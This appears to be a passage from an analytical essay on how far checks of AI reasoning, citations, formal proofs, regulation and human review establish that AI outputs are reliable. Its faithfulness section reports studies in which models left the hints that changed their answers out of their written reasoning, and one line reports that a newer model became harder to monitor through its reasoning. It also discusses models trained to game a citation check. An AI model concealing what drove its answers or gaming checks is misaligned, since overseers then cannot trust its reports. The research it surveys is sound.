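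Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school maths problems. They trained one version of a language model on its own attempts that had reached the right answer, and another on full solutions written by people. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times, and the researchers scored its most common answer. The first got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong and the second 22.3 percent, so supervising the steps made little difference to accuracy.

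It made more difference to the reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, readers found at least one mistaken step in 19.8 percent of those from the outcome version and 11.4 percent of those from the other version. In one flawed solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still calculated the right number of face masks. The percentages are rough because the readers often disagreed. For the outcome version, the figure is 8 percent if only mistakes found by both readers count, and 32 percent if one reader is enough.

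Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions, to choose among the 96 attempts. A reward model trained on people's labels for each step cut the second version's error rate to 14.1 percent. One trained only on whether final answers were right cut it to 14.8 percent. The second reward model's scores matched people's judgments of the steps more often (85 percent) than the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on (77 percent). The researchers suspected that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer again. They warned that this might not hold outside maths, where bad steps are less likely to spoil the result.

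In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the comparison on harder, competition-style problems with far more labels. OpenAI had people mark the steps of 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first bad one, which gave about 800,000 labels. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates. If it gives three steps 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the whole solution scores 0.38. Choosing the attempt this model scored highest, out of many for each problem, solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems.

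Lightman and colleagues then used 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, which the model could not have seen in training. The reward model trained on steps picked a right answer for 72.9 percent of the questions, the one trained on outcomes did so for 63.8 percent, and taking the most common answer was right for 61.3 percent. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed, and step labels again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw almost no difference in accuracy because they had too few step labels, fewer than 10,000.

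Lightman and colleagues' result gives a reliabilist a reason to check the steps, since doing so helped to find more right answers.

### How later work has revised these results

Paying people to read steps is expensive, so developers now often label them automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes a common method in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This score measures how promising the step is rather than whether it is valid, so a false statement that the model usually corrects later could score high. Since the labels come from the answer key, a grader trained on them offers less independent evidence than its name suggests.

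Step graders also make mistakes. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these graders may reward fluent but wrong solutions, and finds them most useful for comparing solutions after a check of the final answer has separated the right ones from the wrong ones. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model trained on step scores alone tended to write steps that looked plausible individually but contradicted one another.

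Combining the two kinds of feedback seems to work better. *PRIME* (2026) compared models that earned a reward for any right answer with models whose steps also had to be consistent with it. The second method raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and from 43.2 to 47.1 percent for one with 14 billion. Both models are small, and leading models may gain more or less. But the result supports Lightman and colleagues' main claim that attention to steps can improve answers. The other papers make it doubtful that step scores could replace answer checks.

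### What flawed steps show about a right answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a much wider gap between answers and reasoning than Uesato and colleagues had. They gave 146 competition problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcomes. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged every step. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those had sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad level had sound reasoning. Common faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples.

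| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 58 | 0 | 100% |
| Flawed reasoning | 59 | 29 | 67% |
| All solutions | 117 | 29 | 80% |

Someone who knew only that a solution came from these models should have given its answer an 80 percent chance of being right. Learning that every step was sound would have raised this to 100 percent, because sound steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. Learning that a step was flawed would have lowered it only to 67 percent. Although a flawed argument is a poor reason to believe its conclusion, the flaw is only weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

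If someone has already looked up the answer in the official key, reading the model's steps can't make it any more likely to be right. The steps could still help her predict how the model will do on other problems. If they show that the model guessed a rule from a few examples, she can expect it to fail when the pattern breaks, much as the X-ray classifier failed on images from other hospitals. So the value of reading the steps depends partly on whether she wants to use this answer or decide whether to use the system again.

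Automatic checks miss some of these flaws. *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems with checkable steps, found arithmetic slips in 0.6 to 14.3 percent of the correct answers from each of the five best models. But a solution that misstates a physical rule and still calculates the right number passes every automatic check in the test, so only a reader can catch the error.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

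People often read a model's written reasoning as a report of how it reached its answer. If the report is inaccurate, they may look for mistakes in the wrong place. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and often test this by planting hints in the prompt.

A tester asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

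Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and also varied a good deal with the kind of hint. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

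| What the hint claimed | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The measured rate at which models disclose what influenced them depends on the method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, or the model had changed. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. None of these figures should be treated as the general rate, but in every version of the test a sizeable share of the reasoning leaves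 out something that changed the answer.

Users who see only the final answer and its short explanation learn even less. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of the text addressed to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 percent of its reasoning and never in its final text. A hospital that wants to check a system's reasoning should therefore find out whether it will get the reasoning itself or only the text written for users.

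Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since no short text could list everything that influenced a model. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of their experiments, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. They also had small models answer the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention it was close to 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for the other two. The models hardly ever mentioned hints hidden in data or visual markers, however many attempts they were given.

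Leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is fake. But the 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because if each attempt had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 89 percent of the time. A pharmacist normally reads one explanation, and if it omits what led to a wrong dose, it can mislead her as badly as an unfaithful one.

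The difficulty of the question also matters. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a simple program to predict two large models' final answers from their internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the program could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it, so the answer was in effect fixed while the model was still writing. On hard science questions, the text followed the internal changes more closely. Written steps may therefore be least informative on routine questions, such as the standard dose of a common drug, which are most of what staff on a general ward ask.

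Newer models may not be easier to follow. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed a substantial fall in how well people could monitor the model through its written reasoning.

### Steps that a checker can verify for itself

Faithfulness matters less when the steps form a complete argument. Suppose a system guesses a dose and then writes a calculation for it, using the patient's real weight and the current guideline. The calculation misrepresents how the system got the dose. But if the inputs and arithmetic are right, it still shows that the dose is right, and a pharmacist can confirm this without knowing anything about the system.

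Checking each step may not show whether the answer is right when the steps leave room for choice. A model might recommend a job applicant because of her surname and then list her real qualifications. Every statement on the list could be true, but the model might have written an equally good list for someone else. An employer who checked every statement would still not know whether the recommendation was good.

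Mathematical proof is the clearest case of steps that leave no such room. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) contains a short example, which proves that, for any statements A and B, if A is true, then B implies A. The full proof follows.

1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
3. A is true, by line 1.
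4. So B implies A. (This uses up the assumption in line 2.)
5. So if A is true, then B implies A. (This uses up the assumption in line 1.)

A proof checker confirms that line 3 repeats an existing assumption, that lines 4 and 5 follow by a rule of logic, and that the conclusion no longer depends on any assumption. If line 3 had been some other statement C, the checker would have rejected it, however convincing the explanation. A proof of a research result may have many thousands of lines, but the computer checks each in much the same way, whether a mathematician wrote them, a language model generated them, or someone typed them at random.

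A programmed check differs from a step grader's score. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, a step grader is a learned model that predicts whether a step is good, while a programmed check computes the result from fixed rules. *LeanPRM* (2026) tries to get some of the benefits of both by using Lean's verdicts to train a grader for proofs in ordinary language. This grader can grade proofs that nobody has translated into Lean, but its verdicts are still predictions.

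A reader still has to look for gaps that Lean permits. Writing "sorry" in place of a proof makes Lean continue as though the proof were there. Quartz (2026) reported that the files for the ten proofs OpenAI published in August 2026 contained no "sorry". A file can also add an assumption as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so someone should check the list of axioms too.

The more serious gap is that Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone translating it into Lean wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The new statement is trivially true, since any even number *n* is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and *n* − 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader might announce that a computer had verified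 Goldbach's conjecture. A person who understands the problem has to compare the formal statement with the original one. Fortunately, the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

The comparison matters more when the same model finds a proof and formalizes it. OpenAI says in the announcement of the August proofs, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. This is harmless for the steps, because Lean checks them. But a model that misunderstood the problem could put the same misunderstanding into the formal statement.

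### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release. OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

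The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The error was in one of the three, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Lean would have rejected an argument that needed the wrong sign, provided that the Lean version followed the manuscript.

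The release lets us compare two grounds for believing a result from the same model. If a result has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can ignore the model's track record once she has checked that the formal statement is the right one. If it doesn't, she has to read the argument or rely on how often the model's other arguments have turned out to be correct.

Nobody knows that rate yet. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised are about 2 percent of the total, but this is not an error rate because mathematicians had not had time to examine the rest. To estimate the rate, they could pick 100 groups at random from those without Lean proofs and check them thoroughly. Sampling groups would be better than sampling single manuscripts because related papers can share a mistake, as the three withdrawn ones did. If 90 of the 100 groups passed, a reader could reasonably give another such result about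 a 90 percent chance of being correct, though she should still want a proof before building on it.

Lean also can't show that a result is new or important. A reader has to check those claims against the existing literature.

### Checking a source against the claim

Most answers from language models can't be proved. System B cites approved sources to support its answers about drugs. Uesato and colleagues say that in question-answering, a right answer may be of little use without its sources, because users can't otherwise tell that it is right.

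A citation can fail in several ways. Suppose B answers that a patient may take 5 milligrams of a drug twice a day, and cites a national guideline. A program can easily confirm that the guideline exists and is on the approved list. Someone who opens it may find that it gives a different dose. Or it may give the dose B cited, but only for patients with healthy kidneys, and this patient's kidneys are failing. In that case the quotation is accurate, but the source doesn't support the answer. The guideline might also be out of date or wrong, which reading it more carefully won't reveal.

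Even experts can easily miss such a gap. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A well-known website did list them as open, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The listing therefore didn't support the claim that nobody had solved the problems before, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

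A reader can examine a source, like a Lean proof, without relying on the model's account of itself. It doesn't matter whether B consulted the guideline first or found it afterwards to justify a guess, as long as the guideline supports the dose for this patient. The order matters more when sources disagree. A system that starts with an answer may cite the one study that supports it and leave out five that contradict it, and a reader who checks only the cited study will find nothing wrong.

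### When a check makes the answer more probable

A check on an answer works like an indicator of a system's reliability. Passing the check makes the answer more likely to be right only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones.

Without its reviewer, System B gets 920 of 1,000 answers right. Compare two ways of checking its citations, with invented pass rates.

| | Does the cited source exist? | Does the source support this answer for this patient? |
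|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 99% (911 of 920) | 95% (874 of 920) |
| Wrong answers that pass | 95% (76 of 80) | 20% (16 of 80) |
| Chance that an answer that passes is right | 92.3% | 98.2% |

Confirming that the source exists hardly changes the chance that the answer is right, because nearly all the wrong answers have real sources too. But a "source verified" label makes an answer look much better supported, and if it made the pharmacist less careful, she could make more mistakes than before. Checking what the source says is far more useful, though it holds back 46 right answers along with 64 wrong ones.

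Uesato and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind. When they let their system decline the 30 percent of problems on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, the error rate among the answers it gave fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent. Out of every 1,000 problems, it would decline about 122 that it would have got wrong and 178 that it would have got right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether a person can deal with the declined problems.

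A check can also lose its value once developers train a model to pass it. Suppose that B's developers reward it for citing passages that look relevant, and that wrong answers then pass the second check 80 percent of the time instead of 20. An answer that passes would be right only 93.2 percent of the time, although the check hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore measure the pass rates on the version of B it uses. Lean is much harder to spoil because training can't make an invalid proof valid, though a model might still learn to choose formal statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.

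A reliabilist can count all of these checks as part of the process, as she would count B's reviewer. The relevant process is then "accept B's answer if its source supports it", which is right 98.2 percent of the time. With a strong enough check, the process can be far more reliable than the model. If only one in 100 of a model's attempted proofs succeeds, nobody should believe an unchecked one. But if Lean rejects the 99 failures, a mathematician can believe the remaining proof once she has confirmed that it proves the right statement.

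The reliabilist would drop the check that a source exists if its 0.3 points were not worth the resources it used. A teacher, however, has a reason to care about the steps even when the answer is right, since a pupil who copies the face-mask solution will learn a false belief about the number of days in a day.

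## What courts and regulators accept, and whether human review improves accuracy

Most rules set by courts and regulators combine the two standards. They require certain results, such as a low error rate, and certain procedures, such as keeping records, using approved tests or having a human reviewer. For some of these procedures, there is little evidence that they prevent or reveal errors.

### Expert evidence in US courts

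Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses in US federal courts, such as a toxicologist who tells a jury what killed someone. Under the text in GovInfo's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), the side that calls the expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
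- it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that a method is reliable, and the rule does not set a minimum accuracy for the method. A judge who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a blood test almost never fails may admit it, but she may well exclude a test that she is certain is right only 60 percent of the time.

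Federal judges used to ask whether scientists in the relevant field generally accepted the principles behind a piece of evidence. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), judges must now decide for themselves whether those principles are reliable. The change began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Komorn Law's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Rule 702* (2020) reproduces the Court's list of factors a judge may consider: whether anyone has tested the technique, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists widely accept it.

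Only one item on the *Daubert* list, the error rate, is directly about results. The others are evidence that a technique works, and none is compulsory, because the Court called the inquiry "flexible". The list therefore resembles the version of computational reliabilism that treats indicators as evidence.

The Court also told judges to consider only an expert's principles and methods, not her conclusions. A reliabilist can agree with much of this, even though it sounds procedural. The judge usually doesn't know which side's expert is right, and a bad method, such as astrology, can still happen to produce a correct conclusion.

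However, even an expert with a good method must not claim more than the method can show. For example, a handwriting examiner whose method goes wrong once in 20 comparisons must not testify that she cannot be mistaken. Open Casebook explains that the committee behind the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 wanted to make it clearer that judges may assess an expert's conclusion as well as her method.

### A proposed rule for AI evidence without an expert

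Rule 702 applies to witnesses, and it is unclear whether it covers AI output offered without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of face-recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says that a party offering an AI estimate of damages usually only has to show that the estimate is relevant and authentic. Showing authenticity requires much less proof than showing that an expert's method is reliable.

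In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion if it came from a witness. The evidence would then have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, would be exempt.

Comments on the proposal split partly along reliabilist and proceduralist lines. According to Furman, some people wanted to require an expert every time. Others replied that unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable without an expert.

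The committee's May 2026 redraft is a compromise. A party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify the other side. The committee's explanatory note lists what judges would usually consider.

| What the judge would consider | What it mainly concerns |
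|---|---|
| Whether tests have validated the system in circumstances like those of the case | Results |
| Whether the training data represent the population involved | Method, as a clue to results |
| What records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output | Method, and the chance to challenge it |
| Whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system | Method of testing |
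| Whether the other side knows enough about how and why the system works | The chance to challenge it |

According to the draft's note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

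Suppose a patient sues the hospital and offers as evidence System A's finding that two of her drugs were dangerous together. System A's lack of any record would count against her. The pharmacy's trial might still persuade the judge if it included drugs like hers and the judge considered 30 errors in 1,000 a low rate, for which the note gives no figure. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model reaches an answer, so the presumption might apply to almost all of them, although the note describes inexplicable systems as something that "can sometimes" happen.

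Even if the judge admitted the verdict, the hospital's lawyers could not cross-examine A. They could call their own expert or show that A's answers were inconsistent, perhaps by asking it the same question again. The note suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### Why the proposal has stalled

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The US Department of Justice cast the only vote against publishing it. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a letter in which the department argued that existing rules already cover machine-generated evidence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice complained the rule could make it harder to use ordinary evidence such as location data and surveillance footage.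 Others feared that only rich parties could afford the technical experts. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Commercial secrecy is another difficulty. A hearing on reliability would probably cover a system's error rates, training data and validation studies, but National Law Review points out that makers of the best forensic tools are often reluctant to disclose how they work. Secrecy may justify withholding some of this information, but it is a poor excuse for having no error rate, because a company can let an independent laboratory measure one without publishing the code.

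On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In September the *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) listed it only as a possible rule still under consideration. The experts met the committee on 15 October and, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

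Ontario has moved faster and puts more weight on disclosure. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would require disclosure of the AI system, training methods and prompts behind AI-generated evidence in civil cases, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Judges would still decide whether the evidence was reliable. With the prompt, the other side can rerun it or show that its wording favored a particular answer, even without understanding the model.

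### Lawyers must read the cases they cite

Courts are much stricter about lawyers' own use of AI. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. His opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, 21 of which were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI programs to look for errors, but had not read the final text before filing it. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whether it comes from AI or any other source.

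This duty does not depend on how accurate the tool is. Even if a research program invents only one citation in 1,000, a brief with 30 citations has about a 3 percent chance of containing at least one invented case. But a lawyer whose program never invented anything would still breach the duty by filing citations she had not read, even if they were all correct.

A reliabilist could defend the rule on practical grounds. Lawyers are poorly placed to measure how often their software is wrong, looking up a case takes minutes, and even a real case may not support the argument it is cited for. An exception for accurate tools would lead to disputes about which tools qualified. The duty also has a purpose that an accurate tool couldn't serve, since the lawyer's signature identifies a person who answers to the court and the client for what the brief says.

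Opposing lawyers cannot be relied on to catch invented cases. In *Noland*, the court refused to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the invented cases either.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already imposes a similar duty in federal courts, requiring lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing. A committee was due to consider on 21 October 2026 whether to add a special certification about AI. Baker Botts reports that the committee's agenda papers recommended against one, on the grounds that the current rule already gives courts the tools they need.

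### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and some products that could injure people. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

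| Article | What it requires or provides | Mainly results or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Results |
| 17 | A written quality management system, covering design, testing, data and the reporting of incidents | Procedure |
| 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its outputs and stop it | Procedure |
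| 43 | An assessment, before sale, of whether the system meets the requirements | Procedure |
| 40 | A presumption that a system meets the requirements if it follows official European standards that cover them | Procedure, in place of direct proof |

Article 15 comes closest to a reliabilist standard, but it sets no numerical threshold. The maker must state the system's accuracy, and how that accuracy was measured, in the instructions for use. The appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose. The maker has considerable freedom to choose a flattering measure, and could truthfully report 98 percent accuracy for the program that calls every patient healthy.

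Article 43 often doesn't require an independent assessment. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the maker checks its own quality system and technical documents. An outside body must assess some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, unless the maker has fully applied the relevant standards.

Article 40 allows a maker to use compliance with a standard in place of other proof. How much that compliance shows about accuracy depends on what the standard requires. If it required 95 percent accuracy on a realistic set of cases, a buyer could learn a good deal about a system's results from its compliance. But a system with 70 percent accuracy might comply with a standard that required only that the maker choose a measure, run a test and keep the records. The authorities would then have to judge separately whether 70 percent was appropriate.

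Even when a system complies with the Act, Article 82 lets national authorities order its maker to deal with a risk it poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. In this respect, the Act does not treat following approved procedures as sufficient.

### How the FDA assesses medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI programs as medical devices. Most of them have reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Devices with the highest risk need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective.

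The company often submits results, such as the share of tumours its program finds and how often it raises a false alarm. But equivalence is a comparison, and its value depends on how good the older device is. Suppose reviewers accepted each new program if it found at most 2 percentage points fewer tumours than the last. After five generations, a program could find 10 points fewer than the original without ever failing a comparison. (The margin is invented.)

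Medical device makers must also follow procedures for design, complaints and corrections. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have largely incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. So the FDA uses both test results and procedures as evidence, and a company whose device tests well must still keep proper records.

The FDA handles updates to AI devices through predetermined change control plans, for which it issued final guidance in December 2024. In the plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application.

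Suppose a company plans to retrain a program on scans from new hospitals. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 95 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set and to do no worse on any age group. If the FDA approves the plan, it approves a procedure for versions that don't exist yet, but the procedure includes a test of results. This seems better than approving all future versions untested or requiring a new approval after every small change. However, if the company uses the same test set for many versions, it may gradually fit the program to those cases, so the FDA would have good reason to ask for new ones.

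### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Article 14 of the AI Act rests on a common regulatory assumption that a person overseeing an AI system can notice when it goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He thought the policies could even do harm by making governments feel safe using faulty systems and shifting the blame to the people who operate those systems. Green proposed requiring agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

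*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how people did alone, how an AI system did alone, and how the two did together. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of about 2.3 points.

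| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People therefore gained a lot from AI help, but where the AI was better than they were, their involvement usually made the result worse. On decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They seemed to do better than either alone on creative tasks, such as writing, but the experiments included few of these tasks and the gain could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no clear difference. These experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the averages may not hold now, but the pattern has a simple explanation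 that doesn't depend on the technology.

A reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a pharmacist corrects half of a system's mistakes but also wrongly changes 2 percent of its right answers. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers from System A and from System B without its usual reviewer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 970 | 920 |
| Mistakes corrected | 15 | 40 |
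| Right answers spoiled | 19 | 18 |
| Right after review | 966 | 942 |

The same pharmacist makes B better and A worse. In general, if a system is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*.

With *c* at one half, she must spoil fewer than about 15 in 1,000 of A's right answers. For a system that is right 999 times in 1,000, she must spoil fewer than about 1 in 2,000. So as systems improve, a reviewer who once helped may start to reduce accuracy unless she becomes more careful about overruling them. Counting only right answers can mislead, because review of A might still be worthwhile if the 15 mistakes she corrected were dangerous and the 19 she introduced only caused delays.

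### Recent experiments on review

Later experiments have tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's advice. All had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. Training and medical knowledge did not stop them from being misled. The study had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring the advice.

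The AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, and reviewers in hiring have done no better at resisting bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its recommendations in up to about 90 percent of choices. Human review therefore did little to correct a strongly biased system in this experiment.

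The breast-screening trial by Lang and colleagues is more encouraging. The AI scored each scan, and generally only the highest-scoring scans went to two readers instead of one. In results published in 2026, covering more than 105,000 women, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group where two readers checked every scan. This met the trial's goal of showing that the AI group did no worse.

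The radiologists examined the scans themselves rather than approving a finished answer, and the AI mainly helped decide which scans warranted a second opinion. System B's reviewer could do something similar by writing down her own answers to the riskiest queries before looking at B's. She would be slower, but B's mistakes could not influence her first judgment.

The evidence supports neither a general requirement of human review nor a general objection to it. A hospital can test whether its reviewer improves accuracy by secretly mixing answers it knows are wrong with right ones and recording how many of each she changes. The wrong answers should resemble the system's real mistakes, because obvious errors would make her look more vigilant than she is.

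### Whether certified systems perform better

Schmidt and Blatt expect ordinary users to rely on certifiers, so it matters whether certified systems are more accurate. No study seems to compare certified AI systems with similar uncertified ones on the same cases. The AI Act can't provide such evidence yet, because its high-risk requirements don't apply until the end of 2027.

Two studies of AI medical devices do not show that FDA review made the devices more accurate. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 126 of them, the companies reported only retrospective studies, which test a program on data that hospitals had already collected. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 authorised AI devices at least once, and that about 43 percent of the recalls came within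 a year of authorisation. The recall rate does not measure how often the devices make errors, and recalls partly show that the system for correcting faults is working.

The effect of certification would be hard to measure even with better data, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, and their products would then do better even if the certificate added nothing. A regulator could learn more by testing products before and after certification, on cases their makers had never seen. It could also publish how often the products it rejected would have failed. Until someone does this, a certificate is roughly as trustworthy as the tests behind it, so a hospital should ask to see them.

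### What accuracy doesn't measure

Some of these procedures have purposes other than accuracy, which would still matter if a system were 99 percent accurate. The lack of evidence that the procedures make outputs more accurate is therefore not a decisive objection to them. The moral "wrapper" of Smart and colleagues is meant to let people contest a decision and have someone answer for it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Notice under the draft Rule 707 would give the other side time to prepare a challenge.

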